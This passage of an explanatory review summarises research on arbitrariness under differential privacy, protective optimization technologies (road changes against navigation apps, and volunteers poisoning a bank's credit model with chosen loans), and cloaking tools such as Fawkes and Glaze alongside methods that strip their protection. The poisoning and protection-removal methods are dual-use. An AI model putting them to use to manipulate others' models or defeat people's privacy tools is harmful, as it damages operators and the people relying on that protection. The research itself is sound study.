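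Different noise would have moved the parameters elsewhere, and the next step would have started from there. Neither DP-SGD nor objective perturbation has a simple formula for how much the resulting models disagree, so Kulynych and colleagues trained many models and measured the disagreement.

### What happened in the experiments

They used four small datasets of real records on credit card applications, couples' choice of contraception, breast tumours and skin diseases. For each of eight privacy levels between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2.5, they trained 5,000 logistic regression models with objective perturbation. The last column of the table gives the average AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 50% for guessing.

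| Dataset | Records | Average disagreement at ε = 2.5 | At ε = 1 | At ε = 0.5 | AUC at ε = 2.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 830 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 85%, 76% |
| Contraception | 1,473 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 68%, 58% |
| Dermatology | 358 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 83%, 62% |
| Credit | 653 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 62%, 52% |

The credit result is less alarming than it sounds because at ε = 0.5 those models were hardly better than guessing, and no bank would use them. Their AUC also had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so models with the same privacy guarantee performed very differently. Kulynych and colleagues kept the worst models because choosing models by their accuracy can itself break the privacy guarantee.

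The mammography data is better evidence because its models remained useful. At ε = 2.5, half the patients had a disagreement of 0.04 or less, but for one in twenty it was at least 0.96. One 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour had a disagreement of about 0.55, which means that roughly 84% of the models gave the right answer. At the stricter privacy setting of ε = 0.5, only 58% did. A doctor relying on one of those models would have got an answer little better than chance for this patient, although the average AUC was still 76%.

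Disagreement also differed between groups. In the contraception data, it was higher on average for people aged 16 to 30 than for those aged 30 to 40. The gap narrowed at stricter privacy levels, but only because everyone's disagreement approached 1.

For a larger test, Kulynych and colleagues trained neural networks with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 images in ten classes, and treated each class as a separate yes-or-no decision. Lowering ε from 5.59 to 2.22 raised the average disagreement from 0.06 to 0.11 and its 95th percentile from 0.59 to 0.81. They could train only 50 models per privacy level. With so few models, their bound allows an error of about 0.95 for a single image, so it guarantees almost nothing, though the actual errors were well below the bound in the one example they checked.

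### How much does privacy add?

Two runs of ordinary training can also produce different models, because a neural network usually starts from random parameters and sees its training records in random order. The CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't include a comparison with ordinary training, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement would remain without privacy noise.

The logistic regression experiments separate the effect of the noise added for privacy from that of other randomness in training. Without that noise, logistic regression has a single best solution, so retraining on the same data gives the same decisions. All the disagreement between the private models therefore comes from the added noise.

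Kulynych and colleagues tested whether the noise matters only because it makes models less accurate. They compared models of similar accuracy at different privacy levels, using artificial data with 20,000 test records so that they could measure accuracy precisely. Disagreement still varied with ε. For the most affected 5% of records, it could reach 0.8 when accuracy was only one percentage point below the best possible. A more accurate training method will therefore not necessarily make decisions less arbitrary.

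Very high accuracy does limit the average disagreement between models, though. Bao and Bindschaedler retrained image classifiers with 500 random seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices. When they trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch, the gap between the best and worst accuracy was 3.6 percentage points without privacy and 5.6 at ε = 4. When they started from a network already trained on other images, average accuracy was 97.8% even at ε = 1. Two such models are each wrong about roughly 2% of the images, so they can disagree on at most about 4%. A hospital with suitable public data to train on first could limit arbitrariness this way, although a few patients might still get essentially random predictions.

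*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) varied the features, batch size, learning rate and optimisation method as well as the random seed. It found that changing only the seed underestimates multiplicity, which makes ordinary training look more consistent than it is. A bank that trains without differential privacy still has to choose features and training settings, and some of its decisions will depend on those choices. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a survey of this research, treats some arbitrariness as unavoidable in any model that learns from limited data.

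Other measures of multiplicity can make it look worse. Ambiguity, a common one, counts everyone for whom at least one acceptable model reverses the decision. It counts an applicant approved by 99 of 100 models the same as one approved by 50, although their disagreements are 0.04 and 1. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the overlap between models' predictions matters more than the number of different models. Even when many models are equally good, multiplicity may be much milder than a worst-case analysis suggests.

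### Is an arbitrary decision unfair?

Kulynych and colleagues argue that a decision is hard to justify if it depends on the training noise instead of on facts about the person. A bank can tell a rejected applicant that its model is accurate on average, but it can't explain why the applicant should accept this model's decision when other equally accurate and private models would have approved the loan.

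One reply is that random decisions can be fair. If two people are equally qualified for one job, a lottery treats them alike, whereas choosing alphabetically always favours the same person. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), which studies how limited resources are allocated, cites work by Jain and colleagues on the need for randomisation in such cases. Kulynych and colleagues answer that in private training the lottery happens only once. The finished model is deterministic, so an applicant who loses because of the noise loses every time they apply with the same record. The noise also doesn't give everyone the same odds, as the two applicants with scores of 1 and 3 show.

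Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman make a better case for inconsistency. They worry that a person could be shut out everywhere because all lenders use the same system. Suppose five lenders train separate private models, each with a 30% chance of approving an applicant. The chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, compared with 30% if all five share a model. The 83% figure assumes that the applicant can apply to all five and that the lenders' errors are independent.

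This argument doesn't apply to medicine. A patient with a malignant tumour needs the right diagnosis, and another hospital's model, trained with a different random seed, is little help if the patient has no reason to seek a second opinion. Kulynych and colleagues make a similar distinction between credit and healthcare. The case against arbitrary decisions is therefore strongest where a model's decision is hard to appeal and a mistake does lasting harm.

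Multiplicity can also be useful because developers can choose the fairest or easiest to interpret of several equally accurate models. Private training largely removes this benefit, because choosing between models by how they treat customers' records can break the privacy guarantee. The bank also can't make its decisions less arbitrary by publishing a fixed random seed, because they would still depend on that seed. Bao and Bindschaedler point out that an attacker who knows the seed also knows more about the noise, which breaks the privacy guarantee.

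In many institutions, a person makes the final decision and may correct or ignore the model. Research on multiplicity has generally not tested whether differences between models affect these final decisions, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). The disagreement figures measure differences in what the models recommend, so the effect on patients or borrowers could be smaller.

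### Averaging several models

The usual remedy for multiplicity is an ensemble, a group of models that vote or average their scores. If each model approves an applicant with probability 0.7, a majority vote of five models approves with probability 0.84, and disagreement falls from 0.84 between two single models to about 0.55 between two such ensembles. If each model approves with probability 0.5, voting doesn't reduce disagreement. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that cost and response time often keep ensembles small, so their predictions can still be inconsistent.

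In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) found that ensembles reduced multiplicity on every medical dataset they tested. They recommend referring a case to an expert when the models disagree. But models can also agree on a wrong answer, as theirs did for some chest X-rays, probably because they shared the same biases.

With private models, an ensemble also weakens the privacy guarantee. In output perturbation, averaging the parameters of four noisy models halves the noise. By the formula for σ, a single model with twice the ε has the same amount of noise, so the bank could have made its decisions equally stable by training that one, less private model. For DP-SGD, the simplest accounting rule adds the values of ε, so four models trained at ε = 1 have a combined guarantee of ε = 4.

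Publishing several models can reveal more about the training data even when none of them uses differential privacy. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, using simple decision trees on data about reoffending. More varied collections of trees allowed more accurate reconstruction of the training data. Variety also helped security, because a defender whose model was attacked could switch to an equally accurate one on which the attack might fail.

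An operator can instead keep the models secret and publish only their answers, an approach called private prediction. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes the most common version, a noisy vote like the one among PATE-GAN's teachers. Each answer uses some of the privacy budget, so the operator can give only a limited number. *Private Prediction via Shrinkage* (2026) builds on a method that uses the budget only on hard cases, where the vote is close. But a little noise can easily reverse a close vote, and the people in these cases benefit most from a stable answer.

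Telling people how arbitrary a decision is can also leak private information. If a hospital refers patients to an expert whenever its private models disagree, the referral can reveal something about the training data. Retraining to estimate disagreement also breaks the original privacy guarantee unless the auditor accounts for the extra models. Kulynych and colleagues left open how to report arbitrariness privately.

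*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) describes how organisations that train a model together can estimate how common arbitrary decisions are. Each organisation counts how many of its records fall into each range of disagreement, adds noise to the counts and sends them to the server. The totals don't identify the people affected, so a patient still wouldn't know whether a decision about them was arbitrary. The noise can also badly distort the counts when some ranges are nearly empty.

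### Setting the noise by the attack risk

If noise makes decisions arbitrary, a bank should avoid adding more than it needs. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* that the usual procedure often adds too much. Developers choose an ε, typically between 2 and 10, and a tiny δ. They set the noise to match, and only then convert ε and δ into the risk of an attack. The conversion overstates the risk because a single pair of ε and δ values doesn't fully describe the protection the noise provides.

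Suppose a bank can tolerate a membership attack that wrongly flags 5% of the people outside its data. Under the usual conversion, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the attacker could detect up to 13.6% of the people inside it. By the exact calculation, simple Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of about 3.73C to meet this ε and δ, somewhat less than the earlier formula gives. With that much noise, the best possible attacker can detect about 8.4%. If the bank accepts 13.6%, it can cut the noise roughly in half, to about 1.83C.

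Kulynych and colleagues automate this for any standard private training method. The user chooses the acceptable rate of false alarms and the highest share of members an attacker may detect. A program then searches for the least noise that keeps the best possible attacker within those limits. For DP-SGD, it reduced the noise by up to half. When they trained the language model GPT-2 to recognise positive and negative text, accuracy rose by up to 18.3 percentage points at the same guaranteed level of risk.

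Another way to choose the amount of noise is to limit the attacker's advantage, which is the share of members detected minus the rate of false alarms. This allowed up to 3.5 times less noise, but it can leave people exposed to an attacker who raises few false alarms. With the advantage capped at 0.5, an attacker with a false-alarm rate of 10% could in the worst case detect about 30 percentage points more members than under the usual procedure. Kulynych and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the rates of false alarms and missed members directly, though they leave open which limits would satisfy privacy law.

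With output perturbation, less noise necessarily makes decisions more consistent. With C = 0.2, halving the noise as in the bank's example would cut the disagreement for the applicant with a score of 1 from 0.33 to 0.01. It would also reduce actual privacy, raising the attacker's best detection rate from 8.4% to 13.6%. The bank therefore benefits only if it was already willing to accept the higher rate.

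No formula gives the size of the benefit for DP-SGD. The 2024 experiments report accuracy but not disagreement between retrained models, so they don't show that the method makes individual decisions less arbitrary. The 2023 results make an improvement likely, because disagreement fell on every dataset as ε rose. But the gain in accuracy doesn't show how much the most affected patients would benefit. To find out, a hospital would have to retrain its model at both noise levels and compare the decisions for each patient.

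## Can people harmed by an algorithmic system resist it from outside?

Most remedies for harmful algorithms depend on the operator. For example, only a bank can retrain its credit model to find out how arbitrary its decisions are. Protective optimization technologies (POTs) let the people affected act without the operator's help. In *POTs* (2018, presented at a conference on fairness in computing in 2020), Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues designed one for a town that navigation apps had filled with traffic and another for people whom a bank wrongly refused loans. Both worked in simulations, but the first slowed trips for the town's residents and the second left the bank with more bad loans.

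### What fairness methods leave out

Researchers in algorithmic fairness measure whether a system treats groups of people differently and look for ways to reduce any difference. For example, a bank might adjust its credit model until the model wrongly refuses the same share of men and women. Kulynych and colleagues credit these researchers with explaining how algorithms discriminate, but object that they consider only an algorithm's inputs and outputs, treat discrimination as the only harm, and trust the operator to apply the remedy.

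They borrow terms from software engineering to show what inputs and outputs leave out. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) separates the machine, the programmed computer, from the environment, the part of the world where people install the machine and judge its effects. For a lift, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors and the passengers. The machine connects to this environment only at certain points, such as the motor switch and the floor sensors. If a passenger gives up and walks away, the machine can't detect it.

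A requirement describes what should happen in the environment, for example that the lift should come when somebody presses the button. A specification describes only what the machine must do at its points of contact with the environment, such as switching off the motor when a certain sensor comes on. A machine that meets its specification satisfies the requirement only if the engineers were right about the environment. If they think the lift stops 8 inches after the motor switches off, but it takes 20, the lift will stop a foot too high even if the program follows its specification.

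Kulynych and colleagues argue that most fairness methods build fairness into an algorithm's specification without checking what happens in the environment. They imagine an algorithm that distributes police patrols fairly among neighbourhoods. If encounters with the police are more dangerous for minorities, the same number of patrols still harms them more.

A system can also harm people who never use it. A rental platform such as Airbnb might treat all its hosts and guests alike and still drive up local rents. Neighbouring tenants don't appear in the platform's data, so a fairness test of that data will not detect this harm. Equal treatment also helps little when an algorithm allocates something harmful, such as unsafe flats, to everyone.

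Even a well-meaning operator may be unable to fix the harm. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues give the example of Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players look for creatures in real places, in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018). Fewer creatures appeared in rural areas and majority-black neighbourhoods because of gaps in the data behind the game's maps, and the company had trouble correcting this. Other operators benefit from the harm. Uber, for example, could give all its drivers an equal chance of finding passengers and still keep everyone's pay low. Overdorf and colleagues acknowledge that some fairness research considers wider effects, such as those on public safety.

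### The benefit an operator overlooks

Kulynych and colleagues first model an operator who wants to benefit society. Let θ stand for the system's settings. U(θ) is the operator's own utility, such as its profit, and B(θ) is the true benefit to everyone the system affects. The operator doesn't know B and relies on an estimate, B̂(θ). It considers the settings that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting would raise U or B̂ without lowering the other, and picks the one with the highest B̂. Call that setting θ*. An operator who knew the true benefit would do the same with B and pick θ°. The externality is the difference in true benefit between the two:

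ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°).

A negative value is the benefit that society loses because the estimate was wrong.

The table shows invented scores for a navigation app with three possible settings. The company's estimate covers only the app's users, who like to save time but dislike narrow side streets. The true benefit also includes the effect on residents of a town beside the highway.

| Setting | Company's utility, U | Estimated benefit, B̂ | True benefit, B |
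|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the fastest route | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Go through town only for large savings | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Stay on the highway | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The company estimates that staying on the highway is worse than either alternative for both itself and society, so it rules that option out. It then sends drivers through town only for large savings, because this has the highest estimated benefit. The true benefit of this choice is 3. If the company had known the true benefits, it would have kept drivers on the highway, for a benefit of 5. The externality is therefore 3 − 5 = −2. A company that cared only about its own utility would always choose the fastest route, and the loss would be 4.

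The operator in this model puts benefit to society ahead of its own profit. A setting with the highest estimated benefit is Pareto-optimal as long as the operator breaks ties in its own favour, so the procedure amounts to maximising estimated benefit and considering profit only in a tie. Such an operator can still do harm if it misjudges what society needs.

Kulynych and colleagues also estimate that the loss grows roughly with the square of the error if the utilities are smooth functions with a single peak. For example, if it would be best to send 5% of drivers through the town, an app that sends 15% is off by twice as much as one that sends 10%, and does about four times the harm. With only a few fixed settings, as in the table, the loss can jump instead. If the company lowered its estimate for the middle setting from 7 to just below 6, it would switch to the fastest route and the true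 benefit would fall from 3 to 1.

The formula compares the operator's choice with the best available setting, so it misses any harm that every setting causes. A facial recognition system for surveillance might work equally well for all skin colours and still reduce everyone's privacy. ΔB would be zero here if the operator had estimated the benefit correctly, but Kulynych and colleagues still call the loss of privacy an externality, so they evidently use the word for more than their formula covers.

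### Changing the inputs

*Stirring the POTs*, by Gürses, Overdorf and Balsa, describes how developers have moved since the 1990s from delivering software mostly in finished packages to running online services that respond to their users in real time. Outsiders can have some influence over these services by changing their inputs. Overdorf and colleagues report that Uber drivers have turned off their apps at the same time, waited for the apparent shortage to push up fares, and then turned them back on. Residents of streets with heavy through traffic have reported road closures to the navigation app Waze to keep drivers away. Disguising web traffic from an eavesdropper's classifier also works by changing the system's inputs.

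Kulynych and colleagues turn such tricks into a design problem. Let x be the inputs the system would normally receive and x′ the altered ones. Once the operator has the altered inputs, it chooses the settings that serve it best:

θ′ = arg max U(x′; θ).

The POT's designers look for an x′ that leads the operator to settings, θ′, that the designers prefer. They want a low cost of change, C(x → x′), and a high benefit, B_pot(θ′), which they define themselves. This is a bi-level problem because the operator's optimisation is nested inside the designers'.

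The cost plays the same role as adversarial cost in the fraud studies, and the search must again exclude impossible changes. For example, a town can lower a speed limit but can't move the highway. The POT designers' task can be harder than the fraudster's because they may have to predict how the operator's next model will behave, while a fraudster only has to fool the current one.

Ideally, a POT eliminates or at least reduces the harm. Kulynych and colleagues also see some value in a POT that only shifts the harm to where it matters less. They see some value too in provoking the operator into blocking the POT, because this exposes how much control the operator wants to keep.

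### Slowing a shortcut through town

Leonia, New Jersey, is a small town about a mile from the George Washington Bridge into New York City. Drivers had used it as a shortcut for decades. By 2018, apps such as Waze were regularly sending thousands of cars a day through the town, according to its police chief in WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018).

Kulynych and colleagues looked for the least disruptive way to make the shortcut slower than the highway. As in the bot study, they use a graph, but here the nodes are the town's road junctions and the edges are stretches of road with known travel times. Drivers leave the highway at point a and rejoin it at point b. Kulynych and colleagues don't know Waze's algorithm, so they assume it sends drivers through town whenever some route from a to b takes less than t*, the time on the highway.

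The town can slow traffic on any stretch of road, for instance with speed bumps, stop signs or a lower speed limit. The task is to find the set of roads with the smallest total length that, when slowed, makes every route through town take at least t*. Length is the measure on the assumption that changes to longer roads affect the town more.

Suppose every shortcut begins on Bridge Road, which is 800 metres long and takes 2 minutes. Drivers continue on either Elm Street (600 metres, 2 minutes) or Oak Street (1,000 metres, 2.4 minutes). The highway takes 5 minutes, so both routes are faster. The town can make any of these roads take 50% longer. If it slows only Elm Street, drivers will use Oak Street. Slowing both streets increases the two routes' travel times to 5 and 5.6 minutes but changes 1,600 metres of road. Slowing only Bridge Road increases them to 5 and 5.4 minutes and changes only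 800 metres, so that is the best plan.

A real town has too many routes to check one by one. The program therefore gives each junction v a number π(v), and for every road from x to y it requires

π(y) − π(x) ≤ t(x, y) + μ(x, y) · Δt(x, y).

Here t is the normal travel time, Δt is the possible delay, and μ is 1 if the town slows the road and 0 if it doesn't. Adding these inequalities along a route cancels the π terms for the junctions in between, leaving π(b) − π(a) on the left and the route's total time on the right. The program also requires π(b) − π(a) to be at least t*, so every route must take at least that long.

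Kulynych and colleagues applied the method to Leonia and two other places that had reported problems with Waze, Lieusaint in France and Fremont in California. They took the street maps from OpenStreetMap, estimated driving times from the length and type of each road, and used Google Maps to estimate delays at junctions. Leonia's map has 251 junctions and 661 stretches of road, while Fremont's has 9,215 junctions, so the method can handle much larger places.

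Without any changes, the shortcut through Leonia becomes faster than the highway once traffic there slows to about 31 mph. If the town makes its roads take 25% longer to drive, this threshold falls to 26 mph, and with delays of 75% it falls to 19 mph. In Lieusaint, delays of 75% lower the threshold from 16 mph to below 10 mph.

No plan of this kind works in a serious traffic jam. Slowing every road in Leonia by 75% would lengthen a four-minute shortcut to only seven minutes, and any route through town is faster when the highway is at a standstill.

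This protection slows residents down too, because they use the same roads. Kulynych and colleagues measured the increase in the average driving time between any two points in town. It was much larger with delays of 75% than with shorter ones, and larger in Lieusaint than in Leonia. The program minimises the length of road that the town changes, not the delay for residents, so another choice of roads might protect the town with less inconvenience. Kulynych and colleagues expect many of the diverted cars to end up in other places, but a model of a single town can't show how many or where.

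### What happened in Leonia

Leonia itself took a blunter approach, and in January 2018 it banned nonresident drivers from using most of its streets as a rush-hour shortcut. Within months, the ban had moved traffic back to the main roads, and nearby Weehawken had introduced similar rules, according to BTPM (2018), a public broadcaster in western New York. Leonia's own businesses complained that they were losing customers, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018).

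Leonia's police chief called Waze "extremely cooperative" and said it had changed its app to show the closures, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Jersey town closes streets to reduce traffic congestion due to apps*. Opposition came instead from a resident of a nearby town, who sued, and from the state of New Jersey. A judge struck down the ban that August because Leonia had not obtained permission from the state's transport department, according to Fox 5 NY's *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*. CBS News reported that the town also had to notify Waze and other apps, which were still showing the streets as off limits.

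New Jersey's transport commissioner rejected a later set of restrictions in 2020, and the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). She found that the restrictions would create more traffic problems and hazards. She also concluded from the state's traffic counts that drivers leaving the highway to reach the bridge were not the cause of Leonia's rush-hour traffic patterns.

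This contradicts the police chief's account. If the commissioner was right, slowing the shortcut would have inconvenienced residents without removing the main cause of the congestion. The court reviewed the record and agreed with her, but courts generally defer to an agency's expertise in such cases, so its ruling is not independent evidence about the traffic. In 1997, Jackson had cited traffic patterns as an example of what engineers find notoriously hard to predict when they introduce a new system.

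### Repaying loans to change a credit model

The POT for loan applicants depends on people acting together. A bank trains a model on past loans to predict who will repay, and retrains it as new records come in. The model wrongly rejects some applicants who have little money in their bank accounts but would repay. To help these applicants, volunteers take out and repay carefully chosen loans, so that the bank also trains its next model on those records.

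Poisoning means adding records to training data to change a model's behaviour. Attackers usually do it to cause errors, but these volunteers want to correct some. For example, a volunteer with a low balance but a steady job might get a loan under the current model. If enough such volunteers repay their loans, the retrained model may treat a low balance as less of a warning sign, which would also help low-balance applicants without a steady job.

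Kulynych and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 German loan applications, 70% of which had ended in repayment. They trained a logistic regression model on 800 of them and tested it on the other 200. It was right 75.5% of the time, not much better than predicting that everyone will repay.

To find useful loans, they began with applications from people outside the target group who had repaid, and varied the details that an applicant could change. They kept only applications that the current model would approve, because an applicant must get a loan before repaying it. They then added each candidate to the training data on its own, retrained the model and calculated a score. The score rewarded better predictions for the target group and was meant to penalise changes to decisions about anyone else. The volunteers would apply for the loans with the best scores. This is quick for a small model,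 but it doesn't test combinations, so two loans that each help on their own may help little together.

Ten repaid loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced wrongful refusals in the target group by nine. When the bank also received loans from other customers before retraining, the reduction fell to seven. Wrongful refusals outside the target group stayed the same on average.

However, the bank also approved more people who would not repay. This increase became much steeper with the seventh added loan, when the new records began to change how the model treated a loan's purpose. The volunteers could limit the damage by adding fewer loans or giving the penalty more weight, though they might then help fewer applicants.

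The simulation gives the volunteers the bank's training data and lets them retrain copies of its model. Kulynych and colleagues consider this reasonable because poisoning designed for one simple model often works on another. They admit that it is idealistic to expect a group with the right mix of backgrounds and enough money to borrow and repay. The simulation also limits only the number of loans, so it leaves out interest, fees and the months or years until repayment. The poisoning works only if the bank retrains its model on the new loans, and Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026) point out in *Test-Time Collective Action* that people outside the bank can rarely ensure this.

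The nine fewer refusals also might not leave nine people better off, because lenders that set prices according to risk charge poorer people more. Kulynych and colleagues warn of "predatory inclusion", in which people gain access to credit but then lose what they own.

### Who decides what counts as a benefit?

The designers of a POT choose the benefit it should achieve. In the traffic study, B_pot is 1 if Waze sends no cars through the town and 0 otherwise, which leaves out the effects on the next town's residents and on commuters stuck on the highway. The designers can thus overlook people outside their own group, as the company in the navigation example overlooked people who weren't its users. Kulynych and colleagues argue that the people affected know their own needs better than an operator does, which is a good reason to trust Leonia's residents about what Leonia needs, but not about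 what the surrounding towns need.

Kulynych and colleagues doubt that a formula can express social benefit. They say that no function can represent everything people need or the differences in power between them, and that adding up benefits ignores how evenly people share them. They found it hard to justify POTs in these terms, because a tool that reduces the operator's utility looks like a loss when the goal is to maximise that utility.

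Groups with more money and knowledge would also probably build more effective POTs. A rich suburb could hire traffic engineers to divert cars into a poorer one that can't do the same. Kulynych and colleagues worry that such an arms race would leave the people who most need POTs with the least influence. *POTs* models one group at a time, but *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) studies groups with different interests trying to influence the same system.

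Even people who want the same thing may leave the work to others. If the volunteers' loans keep the bank from wrongly refusing an applicant, that applicant benefits without having borrowed anything. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes such free-riding as a classic obstacle to collective action.

### Working through operators and regulators

Fairness researchers can also change systems by persuading the companies and governments that run them. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, a paper for the same 2020 conference, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) accept that technical fixes can distract from the causes of injustice. But they argue that computing research can still support broader change, for instance by measuring a problem or showing what technology cannot do.

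Their best evidence comes from facial analysis software. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that several commercial products worked much worse for women and for people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported improving their products' accuracy for these groups, and further research and campaigning led some governments to restrict or ban facial recognition. None of this required manipulating the systems' inputs. In another case, computing experts told US immigration authorities that no algorithm could reliably judge whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". The authorities later abandoned their plan for such an algorithm.

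Abebe and colleagues also see an advantage in having to state a system's goal precisely. Suppose a city can subsidise one of two households. The money would cut one household's risk of financial ruin from 90% to 80%, and the other's from 40% to 10%. To minimise the expected number of ruined households, the city should help the second. To reduce the risk of the worst-off household, it should help the first. A city that has to write down its goal makes this choice visible, so residents can argue about it. The same applies to a POT. If Leonia had published the definition of B_pot, people in the next town could have seen that it left them out.

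Measurement has its own risks. US employment guidelines treat selecting people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for another as strong evidence of discrimination. Abebe and colleagues note that some employers now focus on meeting this threshold and neglect other kinds of discrimination. They also warn that documenting a problem doesn't guarantee anyone will act, as homelessness shows.

Operators have reasons not to act. Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness for the People, by the People*, point out that fairness measures usually make a model less useful to the company and need internal support. Overdorf and colleagues therefore want regulation, taxation and democratic oversight to make operators take responsibility for the harm they cause, and offer POTs for when they don't. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective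 Action with Multiple Collectives*, likewise describe coordinated user action as a complement to regulation and to better design by companies.

A regulator can consider people whom a POT's designers leave out, as New Jersey's transport commissioner did when she weighed the hazards that Leonia's restrictions would create. But a regulator can also misjudge conditions on a particular street, and residents who disagree may spend years in court, as Leonia did.

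## Do protective technologies keep working when the provider responds?

The POTs for towns and loan applicants worked in simulations where neither the navigation app nor the bank tried to defeat them. Other researchers have since released free programs based on a similar idea. One alters photographs so that face-recognition software learns the wrong features, and others alter artworks to stop image generators from copying them. Later studies found that a company can undo much of this protection by cleaning the images or switching to a newer model. People may do better by coordinating changes to records they can keep updating, but most of the evidence comes from theory and laboratory tests.

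### How cloaking hides a face

Clearview AI collected more than 3 billion online photos and trained a model that can recognise millions of people, without asking them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, proposed that people protect themselves by altering their photos slightly before posting them. A face-recognition model turns each photo into a list of numbers, its features, and gives photos of the same person similar lists. Fawkes takes a photo x and a photo x_T of somebody with very different features. It then looks for a small change δ, which its developers call a cloak, that minimises

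distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(x_T)), subject to |δ| < ρ,

where Φ extracts the features and ρ limits how visible the change can be.

Suppose a model uses only two features. Alice's real photos lie near (1, 1), but the cloaked ones she posts lie near (9, 9). A street camera photographs her, and the model places the photo at (1, 2). That point is 10.6 units from her cloaked photos but only 2 from photos of another woman, Carol, at (3, 2), so the model identifies her as Carol. If the company also finds one uncloaked photo of Alice at (1, 1), that photo becomes the closest match and the protection fails.

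In the Fawkes tests, cloaking protected people more than 95% of the time, and every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When half of a person's photos were uncloaked, protection exceeded 80% if the person set up a second, fake identity. Shan and colleagues warned that friends, employers and the media post photos too, and that a company with many uncloaked photos of someone could defeat the tool.

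### The provider moves second

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photos of 530 celebrities. They protected one person at a time and averaged the results over 20 people. An older recognition model, WebFace, misidentified 8% of photos of unprotected people and 55% to 77% of photos of people who had cloaked all their online pictures.

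A company can remove this advantage by using the tools itself. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran public photos through Fawkes and LowKey, then trained WebFace to give the cloaked and original versions similar features. The model then recognised people who had cloaked their photos as reliably as people who had not. The team also built a detector that found cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall. Detection could be dangerous for users, because the police might take an interest in people who try to hide.

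A company that knows nothing about the tools can defeat them by waiting for a better model. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only for WebFace, the model its developers had designed it against. An April 2021 update made another model, Celeb1M, misidentify every photo, but failed against MagFace, published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against a recognition model that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, an OpenAI model released in the same month as LowKey.

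Updating the tool does not help with photos that a company has already copied. When half of a person's photos had the old Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, Celeb1M misidentified that person only 6% of the time. Faces change slowly, so a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. A cloak therefore has to fool every model that appears over many years, because the company needs only one that works. For most people it is already too late, since a company can train on photos from before the first cloaking tools.

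The company can use a more robust model without making its service worse by running its most accurate model first and turning to the robust one only when the first is unsure. In the tests, this defeated the cloaks without reducing accuracy. The photos were already cropped and aligned, which made the company's task easier than it would be in practice. But the tests counted only the model's first guess, whereas the police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates.

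### Protecting an artist's style

Anyone with about 20 pictures by an artist and a cheap graphics card can train an image generator in under 20 minutes to imitate that artist's style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that the group behind Fawkes built to help artists prevent this. The program first makes a copy of an artwork in a different style. It then changes the original slightly so that its features resemble those of the copy. The picture looks nearly the same to a person, but a generator trained on it learns the wrong style.

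Artists judged the protection successful in about 93% of their ratings, compared with about 5% for unprotected art. The protection still worked at least 88.7% of the time when the researchers used the retraining method that had defeated Fawkes. They suggest that it is harder to undo a cloak's effect on image generation than on face recognition. A weakened cloak may not stop a recognition model from identifying the right person, but it can still spoil the good picture a forger needs.

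That explanation was reasonable, but *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove the protection while keeping the picture's quality. The method adds random noise to protected images, then runs them through an existing program for enlarging pictures that also removes that kind of noise. The program was available before Glaze came out, so forgers could have done this even then.

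Hönig and colleagues asked online workers to compare two kinds of imitations for each of ten artists: those made from unprotected art and those made from "cleaned" images, which are protected art processed to remove the protection. If the cleaning worked perfectly, workers would prefer each kind half the time. For the median artist, they preferred the imitations made from cleaned images in over 40% of comparisons, whether the art had been protected with Glaze or either of two other tools. When the forger could choose the best of four removal methods, imitations of most Glaze-protected artists were indistinguishable from those made without protection.

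Even without cleaning, people preferred the imitations from Glazed images 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues attribute this to a slight difference in the program used to train the generator, which artists can't control. The Glaze study mostly asked artists whether an imitation had failed, while Hönig and colleagues asked members of the public which of two imitations was better. Asking the public is a better guide to lost income, because a customer may accept an imitation that an artist would reject, but the test's ten artists are too few to show who is most at risk.

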